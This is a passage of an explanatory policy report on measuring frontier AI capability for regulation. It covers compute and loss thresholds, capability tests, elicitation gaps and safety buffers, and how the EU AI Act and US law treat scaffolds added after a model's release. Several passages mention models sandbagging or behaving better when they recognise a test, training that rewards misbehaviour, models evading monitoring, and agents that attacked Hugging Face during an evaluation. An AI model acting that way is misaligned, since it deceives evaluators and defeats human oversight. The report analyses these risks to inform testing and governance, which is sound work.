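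Kaplan also fears that a limit on loss would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent Claude models, the larger models had lower misalignment scores, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Either way, a limit on pretraining would also give developers more reason to invest in scaffolds.

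Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a way to slow development. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if someone lifted or broke the limit.

### Progress at a fixed loss

How much would a limit on loss slow progress? Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's pretrained version, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted a line of this form:

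capability score = a − b × loss + c × release date

The number c, the yearly improvement among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so c is 52% of that rate (interval 35 to 75%). If the limit held models at one loss, it would therefore roughly halve progress over two years, from about 27 points to about 14.

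The line fits well, and testing on web text instead of code made little difference, which partly answers the criticism that OpenAI's use of code made recent models look better than they were. But 19 models is a small sample, and using only one company's models could change the estimate considerably. Ivanov also doubts that the result would hold for closed models under a real limit. Companies would then put far more effort into post-training and inference, which could raise the 52%. But some open-weight models may have improved by learning from the outputs of stronger models, and a limit would hold those models back too.

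The estimate excludes any capability users could add with better scaffolds after a model's release, so the effect on deployed systems could be smaller than a halving.

### Effective compute

Effective compute keeps the FLOP as its unit but adjusts for better training methods:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency relative to a reference method

If a training run uses 10²⁵ FLOP and its methods are three times as efficient as the reference, its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies used this measure in their early safety policies to decide when to test a model again. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework used a twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework set a target of testing at every sixfold increase.

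A developer can calculate effective compute by training a series of models with the reference method, plotting their loss against compute, and finding the compute at which the curve matches a new model's loss. The result is very sensitive to small errors in the loss. In the 2020 scaling-laws study, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. On that curve, a fourfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 7%, and a 1% error in the loss changes the effective compute by about 22%.

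Normally only the developer has the data to draw the curve, and it can choose a reference that makes the increase look small. The measure is available during training, but when it is calculated from loss, it misses scaffolds for the same reason loss does. A developer could instead use benchmark scores and test the model in its scaffold, but the adjustment would then be the compute-equivalent gain, which is undefined for tasks that a bare model can't do at any size.

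Two of the policies partly made up for this by also using elapsed time to trigger tests. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every three months of fine-tuning progress, and a 2024 revision of Anthropic's policy called for new tests once six months of fine-tuning and elicitation improvements had accumulated. Elapsed time is a crude trigger, but it can prompt a test with newer scaffolds when no measure of training has changed.

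### Indexes that combine benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale even if they have taken different tests. Epoch AI estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, so that the following formula fits the published scores as closely as possible:

expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a model one unit more able should score 73%. Epoch AI then rescales the abilities to get the scores it publishes.

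If a better scaffold raises a model's score from 50% to 73%, the result looks the same as if the model were one unit more capable. An index can therefore reflect a scaffold's effect only if the testers used that scaffold. Epoch AI found no acceleration in an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, but did find acceleration in its other measures. Test conditions also affect Anthropic's index, where Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and the OpenAI models in their public ones, so the three-point gap may not reflect a difference between the models.

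Kaplan considers such an index harder to game than loss, because a company that wants a low score has to make its product worse or lie about the result. But it could also test the model in a basic scaffold with a small token budget and then sell it in a better one. The outside evaluators he wants to place inside companies could catch this if they chose the scaffold themselves. An index is also available later than loss, because a developer has to finish most of the post-training before the scores mean much.

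Kaplan would combine the index with loss, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of that research AI performs. This measure would reflect improvements in a company's internal scaffolds, because it covers the work the company's agents do, but it would miss scaffolds that customers build.

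### A weighted score

In Watson's *Beyond Compute*, an assessor scores a system from 0 to 10 on thirteen dimensions, one of which is scaffolding and tool use, and calculates a weighted sum. Scaffolding and tool use has a weight of 4%, compared with 7% for training compute and 9% for inference compute. Emergent capabilities and autonomy have the largest weights, at 11% each.

Some of these scores, such as those for compute and model size, are available before training ends, but an assessor can judge emergent capabilities only by testing the system. Many of the other scores are matters of opinion, so a company that scored itself could easily keep its total low. The sum also includes a score for how well the system's goals match human values. Unless the assessor reverses that scale, a better-aligned system gets a higher total, as if it needed more oversight.

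The larger problem is that adding the scores hides a dangerous combination. With Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 went from failing on nearly all the test networks to succeeding on nearly all. If that moved the scaffolding score from 0 to 10, the total would rise by 0.4 points out of 10. The assessor might also raise the scores for autonomy and emergent capabilities, but even raising both from 0 to 10 would add only 2.2 points. A test of whether the system can break into a network would show the change directly.

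## Capability tests as a trigger

A capability trigger requires a developer to take certain steps once a test shows that its model or system has a stated ability. Most existing triggers are promises by AI companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published safety policies, and capability thresholds are one of the elements the policies share.

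### From a feared harm to a duty

A company that writes such a rule names a harm and then decides how much help from an AI system would matter. One harm in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the use of chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A system reaches the threshold for this harm if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. A separate threshold covers new kinds of weapon. A system reaches that one if a well-funded team could use the system in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

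Nobody can safely test for that ability directly, so developers build substitute tests. They might ask the model expert questions about laboratory work. Or they might give volunteers with science degrees a harmless planning task and compare those who have the model's help with those who don't. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in 2024 because the most accurate ones kept changing. It now makes its case with the best evidence available at the time. That keeps the tests up to date, but a company that picks its tests after seeing the model could also pick easy ones.

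The next step is elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance. Testers can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, give it the tools an attacker would have, write a suitable scaffold and allow many attempts. If they skip this work, the model looks safer than it is. In an October 2024 review kept on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, but thought it was unlikely to have missed much.

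Even careful testers miss something, so developers add a margin and act before the measured ability reaches the dangerous level. The last part of the rule sets out what the developer must do. For the first weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain protections that include classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), access controls, payments to people who find ways around the safeguards, and security for the weights. It first applied these protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, when it had not established that the model had reached the threshold but could no longer rule it out.

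Companies can also weaken the duties later. Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

Some thresholds are too vague to establish when a model has crossed them. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the cyber threshold if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at a severe scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, argues that OpenAI's cyber threshold is also too vague. With such wording, two honest assessors could disagree about whether the same results mean the duties apply.

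### Scaffolds and retests at three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most demanding rule about scaffolds. Its testers are supposed to use the best scaffolds available at the time and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI (2026) said in May this framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind aims to use "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", chosen to match the systems people will probably build with the model. Anthropic's 2024 policy required its testers to match the effort it expected from attackers, but its current policy has no rule about scaffolds.

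| Company | Scaffold for the tests | What leads to a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No stated rule | A report every three to six months; the release of a significantly more capable model; an internal model with significantly greater risks |
| Google DeepMind | Appropriate to each threat | The first outside release of a new frontier model; a later version with a material increase in capability that could undermine the earlier safety case |
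| OpenAI | The best available | A new frontier model; an agent that substantially advances capability; a major change in how people can use a model |

None of these rules requires a retest when a customer builds a much better scaffold. Google DeepMind checks for new capabilities after each post-training run, but adding a scaffold doesn't involve one. The company may also test more often if progress speeds up, and tries to learn from how people use its models after release. OpenAI's rule covers new agents that it builds itself, including some that it uses only internally.

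Anthropic's regular reports give it a chance to catch such a scaffold, because each one covers every model the company offers to the public, including those it has assessed before. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to repeat old tests with new scaffolds, so a report could rely on results from a scaffold that customers have since improved on.

The problem is smaller for automating AI research, because the companies can watch that ability develop in their own offices. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. For example, if better methods and more compute normally amount to a ninefold improvement a year, doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, or a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement.

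Anthropic's researchers use its best internal scaffolds, so its measurements include the effect of those scaffolds. Google DeepMind makes the related argument that its own experience is a fair guide, because it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does. That reasoning doesn't apply to cyberattacks or weapons, where, as Google DeepMind acknowledges, other people may work much harder to bring out a dangerous ability than a company does to test for it.

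### Why a low score proves little

If an agent breaks into a test network, the system has that ability. If it fails, the model may be too weak, but the scaffold may also be poor, the token budget too small or the instructions unclear. A test with today's scaffold therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured result and the result with a better scaffold.

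In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) built a simple agent with two command shells and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and two million tokens. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Only the second result would have triggered a rule with a 50% threshold.

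Better organisation explains only part of the 29-point gap. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the top scaffolds usually gave the model more inference and often used knowledge of the benchmark, for example by using separate prompts for finding the bug and writing test cases. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities should still include both, because an attacker can also spend more on inference and tailor a scaffold to the target.

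The gap can also be measured in time. Pimpale and colleagues projected that simple agents would reach 54% in January 2026, so in early 2025 the better scaffold was about a year ahead of their trend. Models then improved faster than projected. Claude 4 Sonnet, released in May 2025, scored about 65% in the minimal loop on the SWE-bench leaderboard, so the scaffold's actual lead was only a few months. A lead of that length still matters if a company tests a model only once, before release.

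On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, they projected a smaller gap for January 2026, with simple agents scoring 55% and the best agents 66%. They thought this was probably because people had put far less effort into improving agents for Cybench. A small measured gap may therefore mean only that few people have tried to improve agents for that test.

Professional evaluators face the same limit. METR's best-known study measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and METR treats the results as reasonable lower bounds. Starace, whose own GAIA comparison found a 28-point gap for one strong model, reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the rest. A government preparing a cyberattack could spend far more time on tuning.

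### The lag in published research

Regulators who rely on academic papers may be further behind. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) covers 12,668 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. It compares the models they tested with the best one publicly available at the time. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag has been growing by about four points a year.

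These figures measure how old or weak the tested models were, not how much a scaffold would have added to them. They also depend on estimated test dates, since most papers don't give one. Among the 746 papers that stated the date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those papers may be more careful than the rest, but the difference from 10.45 is large enough to make that estimate uncertain.

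The audit also found poor reporting of test conditions. Only about a fifth of the full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate how small shortfalls could compound. If nine features of a test, such as its tools, prompts and reasoning settings, each preserve 90% of the best possible performance, and their effects are independent, the test shows 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of what the system can do. The real loss is probably smaller because the effects of scaffold components overlap, as they did in the NanoHarness and Terminal-Bench experiments.

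### How large the safety buffer should be

The usual answer to the elicitation gap is a safety buffer. The developer sets an alert level below the dangerous one and takes action when a model reaches it. The buffer has to cover what a better scaffold could add today and any improvement before the next test:

alert level = dangerous level − current elicitation gap − expected gain before the next test

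Suppose that experts consider a system dangerous once it completes 60% of a set of attack tasks. They think a better scaffold could add 15 percentage points now, and that new techniques will add two points a month. If the next test is six months away, the alert level should be 60 − 15 − 12 = 33%. If it is three months away, the level can rise to 39%. More frequent testing therefore allows a smaller buffer between the alert level and the danger level. This is useful because a large buffer triggers duties for models that may be harmless.

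The estimates could come from experiments. A company could give a separate team a fixed budget to improve the agent, much as Wei and colleagues did with eight hours on one chip, and measure how much the score rises. For inference, it could extrapolate from AISI's finding that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 100 million tokens takes about 5.3 doublings. If each doubling adds three points, the buffer needs about 16 points for inference alone.

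That method fails when a specialised scaffold produces a sudden jump. Incalmo, for example, raised Claude Sonnet 4's successes from 3 to 37 out of 40 test networks. Covering that jump would require a buffer of 85 percentage points, and almost any model that could run a command would then set off the alert. In such cases testers would do better to build the specialised scaffold themselves, but that also takes expertise that a small company may not have.

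Anthropic tried to set a fixed buffer in its 2023 policy. Its tests were supposed to give a warning while a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level. The policy also allowed effective compute to grow fourfold between tests, so in the worst case only a factor of 1.5 remained for better scaffolds and everything else. Heim and Koessler estimate that techniques added after pretraining can be equivalent to multiplying training compute by up to 5 to 20. Testers who already used good techniques would need less room, but 1.5 still looks too small.

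Anthropic could not show that it had even the sixfold margin. In its 2024 review, the company acknowledged that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the margin, and that available techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence. That October, it dropped the sixfold figure, along with a rule to use 1% of compute for elicitation. It replaced them with more general requirements, including informal estimates of how further research would affect the results.

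Google DeepMind still uses alert thresholds, which are meant to warn it if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. It doesn't say how far below the critical level these thresholds are set. When a model crosses one, the company analyses the risk and prepares a response, but if it decides the model is still far from the critical level, it may change the threshold instead. Changing the threshold is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also means that outsiders can't tell from the framework how much margin the company is keeping.

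### Late results, missing tests and models that notice

Another objection is that a capability test comes too late, because someone has to train the model first. By then thieves can steal the weights, and the developer may already be using the model internally. Companies can reduce the delay by testing unfinished versions, and Google DeepMind says it assesses risk at various checkpoints during development. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed.

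Even testing before release can be too late. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, and most of them ran on an unreleased model. A developer therefore needs secure test conditions and some estimate of a model's abilities before the full tests begin. Training compute can help with that estimate because the developer knows the approximate amount before training starts.

Tests also cover only the dangers that people have thought of and know how to measure. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but the company currently tests only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess. Google DeepMind describes its threshold for harmful manipulation as exploratory. Broad benchmarks can show that a model is unusually capable, which is a reason to look for new dangers. Monitoring after release can reveal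 some dangers that the tests missed, but neither method helps much against a harm that is severe the first time it happens.

Existing tests can also stop giving clear results. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Acting as if the model might have crossed the threshold is a sensible response to unclear results, provided the company accepts the extra work each time.

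The hardest objection to answer is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. It might deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave more safely than it would in normal use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Testers can make their tasks look more like real work, search the model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed it is being tested, and train it briefly on good solutions to bring out abilities it may be hiding. They can estimate ordinary elicitation gaps from past improvements, but a larger buffer is a poor defence against deliberate hiding, because a model that hides an ability could score zero however strong it is.

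### What should set off a rule

Heim and Koessler propose using training compute to select the models that deserve attention, then capability tests to determine which safeguards those models need. They argue that a first filter must be easy to measure early, which rules out capability tests. Compute meets that condition, and a cloud provider can check a developer's figure without learning the details of the model. They would also allow precautions based on compute alone, as long as the developer could drop them if tests showed they were unnecessary.

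Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after the release of OpenAI's o1, defends the same design because only a few large companies would have to run expensive tests, while start-ups with smaller models would not. If models just above the threshold proved harmless, the regulator could raise it. The article accepts that the threshold might miss a dangerous model trained with less compute, and suggests also covering smaller models that are as capable as those above it. It calls this "a bit of a fudge", since somebody would have to find out which smaller models qualify.

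Others would drop the compute filter and rely on capability alone. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, raised this possibility in 2024 when he asked whether rules should depend on the cost and amount of computation or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Better scaffolds have strengthened the case for this approach, because a rule based on what the system does would apply equally to a large model and to a small one with expert tools. A developer also could not avoid the rule by keeping the training run just below a compute threshold.

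Transformer objected that regulators would have to order thousands of tests on obviously safe models. Some tests are now cheap enough to weaken that objection. AISI's long cyber runs cost about $10 each, so one attempt at each of 100 tasks would cost around $1,000. Expert time and biology tests with human volunteers would add much more. The regulator would also have to choose a scaffold for each model, and so would face the same elicitation gap as the companies.

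Advocates of a halt to frontier development distrust capability tests. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would prevent anyone from training a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. They argue that tests for dangerous abilities can't account for failures nobody has anticipated. A hard limit would apply before the model existed, so it would work even if the model could hide things from its testers.

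This plan would still use tests. When a new model matched the previous best on a broad set of benchmarks with less compute, experts could lower the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues would add a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. Lowering the limit would help it keep up with better training methods, but experts would need to run the tests with good scaffolds to judge how far to lower it. A lower limit would not affect models that people had already downloaded.

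Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) include the benefits of AI and the danger of authoritarian states building it first. He instead wants laws that slow development and require risk assessments, testing and auditing, with evaluators working inside the companies.

The less one trusts a reassuring test result, the stronger the case for a hard cap over the other two approaches. If a model below the compute filter can become dangerous, the two-stage design could miss it, which favors using capability alone. Claude Haiku 3.5's success with Incalmo suggests that a small model can become dangerous, at least against undefended networks. To catch such cases, the two-stage design could let a regulator run a short set of tests when a powerful new scaffold appears, covering the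 smaller models most likely to benefit from it. Google DeepMind's framework already allows something similar, by letting the company check models behind the frontier for material increases in capability.

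## Which rules apply when a scaffold is added after release

European regulators can already act on either compute or capability, but most duties concerning dangerous abilities fall on the company that trained the model, and someone else may have built the scaffold. Suppose a five-person company in Dublin builds a scaffold like Incalmo, the expert-written layer for attacking networks, connects it to another company's model, and sells the product to businesses that want to test their own defences. The Dublin company has used no training compute because it hasn't trained a model.

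### How a model comes to count as a systemic risk

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A system is a model plus other components, such as a user interface, and the European Commission considers most agents to be systems. The rules on "systemic risk", meaning large-scale danger, apply to the model. If a general-purpose model poses this risk, its provider, usually the developer, must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

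Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model gets this status if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes this once training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

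Annex XIII, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists the criteria for designation. They include the model's size, training data, compute, number of users, and test results that consider "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to". The Commission confirms in its published Q&A that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

This wording lets the Commission take scaffolds into account. If the Dublin company's scaffold made a model far more autonomous, the Commission could designate the model, and the new duties would, oddly, fall on the model's developer rather than the Dublin company.

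The standard may also change, because the Commission expects the level of "high impact" to rise as the best models improve. A model that can break into company networks with the right scaffold might meet the standard one year and no longer meet it two years later, even though it would be just as dangerous. It could still qualify through its reach, since under Annex XIII a model is presumed to have a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

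Suppose the Dublin company uses gpt-oss-120b, which took about half the threshold compute to train and is well behind the most advanced models. Unless the Commission designates the model, nobody has to assess the systemic risk of the finished product.

The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks without a new law. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice on these risks urged the Commission to explore thresholds based on capability. But they were worried that the compute threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, not that it would miss small models with powerful scaffolds.

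### When a builder takes over the developer's duties

The Act doesn't specify when someone who changes a model becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a systemic-risk model. Wei and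 colleagues improved a hacking agent with an eight-hour compute budget, which would have to be about 110,000 times larger to reach that level. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes cases in which a modifier becomes a provider as exceptional.

The Dublin company is even further from the threshold, because putting a model into a system is not the same as modifying it. The weights would be unchanged, and the Commission assumes that a modification involves training on more data. But the one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still try to argue that a scaffold as effective as Incalmo had significantly changed the model's capabilities.

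It wouldn't matter if a much larger model had written the scaffold. The guidelines let the developer of a small model leave out the compute used to train a larger one, even when the small model learns from the larger one's outputs (distillation), which is a closer connection than a scaffold.

However, a builder can become the provider of a model without training anything. A developer may clearly exclude the EU from the places where its model can be distributed or used. If the Dublin company obtained such a model outside the EU and built it into a product for sale in Europe, the Commission would treat the company as the model's provider. If the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the company's five people would have to carry out the full systemic-risk assessment, even though they might know very little about how the developer trained it.

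### The rules for the finished system

In the ordinary case, the Dublin company is probably the provider of a system. Some uses of AI, such as harmful manipulation, are illegal for everyone. A system that talks to people must tell them that it is an AI. Authorities began enforcing these transparency rules on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Heavier duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply only to "high-risk" systems. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of systems would have no duties.

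Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose "as specified by the provider", according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Act lists sensitive areas such as employment, biometrics and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall within them, while a much more capable tool for testing the security of ordinary companies' networks probably would not. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

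If the company later replaces its scaffold with one that is twice as effective, its legal position stays the same. The Commission says that changes to a system have no legal consequences in principle, except that a substantial modification of a high-risk system may need a new assessment.

The builder is entitled to documentation about the model from its provider, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. If the provider breaks the Act's rules, the builder can complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models.

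### Retesting under the Code of Practice

In practice, only a model's developer has to consider what a scaffold built by someone else might do, and only if the model counts as a systemic risk. The EU's Code of Practice is the main guide to this duty. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance with the Act in some other way.

The Code covers models rather than systems, but signatories accept that they should consider the software others may foreseeably integrate a model into and the compute available when it runs, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Their tests must use elicitation that matches both the likely misusers and the expected use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists scaffolding, tools and extra inference compute among the examples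 of such elicitation. Signatories also need a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and later improvements, but the Code doesn't specify how large it must be.

The Code has stricter retesting rules than the companies' own frameworks. A signatory must update its risk report when it has reason to believe its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds. The listed reasons include access to more tools, more inference compute and a material change in how others build the model into systems. A powerful new scaffold from the Dublin company could therefore require a new assessment, even if the developer had changed nothing.

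But the developer has to find out about the scaffold first. The Code suggests watching code-sharing sites, forums and known malware, which would work if the Dublin company published its code but probably not otherwise. After discovering the problem, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to update its report. If the developer added the same tools itself as a deliberate change to the model, it would have to finish the assessment before offering the new version.

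Companies also have a six-month deadline for updates, but only for their most capable models, and they can skip the update if the model's capabilities and the ways it can act haven't changed. The Code lists extra tools among the changes that matter, so unchanged weights alone are a poor basis for claiming this exception. Older and smaller models have no fixed schedule, although an expert-written scaffold may help them most.

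The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models since August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). It can demand information, test models itself, order a recall and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2, 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply.

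*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman publicly pointed to the power to restrict, withdraw or recall models. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents and how they had changed their risk assessments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' compute figures and test results, since the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

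### The United States

American law requires even less of scaffold builders. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They must publish information about each new or substantially modified frontier model and report serious safety incidents. The largest must also publish a safety framework. A company that only writes a scaffold has trained no such model, so it has none of these duties. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 also fall below the threshold.

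New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. The federal executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary framework, so it doesn't oblige the builder to do anything either.

California came closer to covering scaffolds in SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, the bill treated a covered model as a new one only if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Smaller changes produced a "derivative" of the original model. The bill defined derivatives to include a copy combined with other software, which fairly describes a model in a scaffold. The original developer's duty of care extended to derivatives.

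The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has been proposed but not enacted, would use a capability trigger instead. It would ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, so a scaffold could bring a system within the ban without any new training. For now, the Dublin company's main legal risks in the United States come from ordinary law, such as negligence liability and criminal hacking law.

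### Who could answer for the finished system

The model's developer is the obvious party to hold responsible for scaffolds added after release, because it knows the model best and has the staff to test it. It can also withdraw access from a customer whose product is too dangerous. But it can't test every combination of its model with other people's code, and holding it responsible for all of them would give it a reason to forbid useful products.

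A host runs the model on its own computers and may be a different company from the developer. It can see customers' accounts and requests, and can cut customers off. Ansari discusses proposals for cloud companies to check the identity and record the activity of customers who rent computing power for AI development. Such checks are harder for inference, where software sends huge numbers of small requests, than for a few long training runs. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to another company's site that only stores it for download remains the model's provider, and the site does not become one.

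Of these companies, only the builder is certain to have the whole system before customers do. In the Dublin case, it also knows what the scaffold is for. A five-person company could afford a cyber test, though probably not the trials with human volunteers that a similar duty for biology might require.

Scaffolds also have very many builders. Williams and colleagues, in a study of downstream developers that Ansari summarises, conclude that voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers should come before direct regulation of those who fine-tune or scaffold their models. This order makes sense for most products, because a rule for everyone who writes an agent would cover a large part of the software industry. It works less well when the original developer doesn't know about the scaffold or can't stop it.

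A narrow duty could deal with part of this problem by requiring a builder whose agent passes a set level in a standard cyber test to tell the model's developer and check its customers before selling the agent. The Code already requires signatories to give outside companies a way to report serious incidents, but it can't make builders use that channel. Criminal groups would ignore the duty, so it would mainly affect honest companies whose products others might steal or misuse.

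The user decides what to attack. Breaking into a network without permission is generally a crime, with or without AI, so the law already covers the worst use of the Dublin company's product. But the police usually act after the harm, and they first have to find the attacker.

### After the weights are public

If the model's weights are open, the Dublin company can download them and run the model on its own server. No host approves the account, sees the requests or applies a limit, and the developer can't withdraw access. The builder and the user, who may be the same person, are then the only parties with any control over the system.

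The developer still has legal duties after a scaffold is added. The AI Act's exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk, and the duty to assess and reduce risk lasts as long as the model is in use. The Commission could also order a recall, which would remove the model from official download pages and make law-abiding companies stop offering it, but would not delete the copies people already had.

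A developer planning an open release therefore needs a much larger safety buffer. In the earlier example, the developer had to act once a model scored 33% on a set of attack tasks, because the next test was six months away. But once the weights are public, the developer can't effectively withdraw the model after a later test, so the buffer has to cover the model's whole useful life. On the same assumptions, the alert level falls to 9% for a useful life of 18 months. For two years it is below zero, so no score would be low enough. Real gains may level off sooner, and attackers may move to a newer model, but the developer has to judge how likely these are before release.

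Retesting can still reduce the harm. If it shows that a new scaffold lets an old open model exploit a certain kind of weakness, software companies can use the results to decide what to repair first. DNA suppliers could tighten their checks after a similar finding in biology. Many people rent access to large open models because they lack the hardware to run them, and the companies that host these models can add filters or stop offering them.

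The results also matter for the next release. If outsiders raise a model's score by 30 points when its developer had allowed for 15, the developer has good reason to double the allowance for the next model, or to keep that model's weights private until it has seen what people build around the hosted version.
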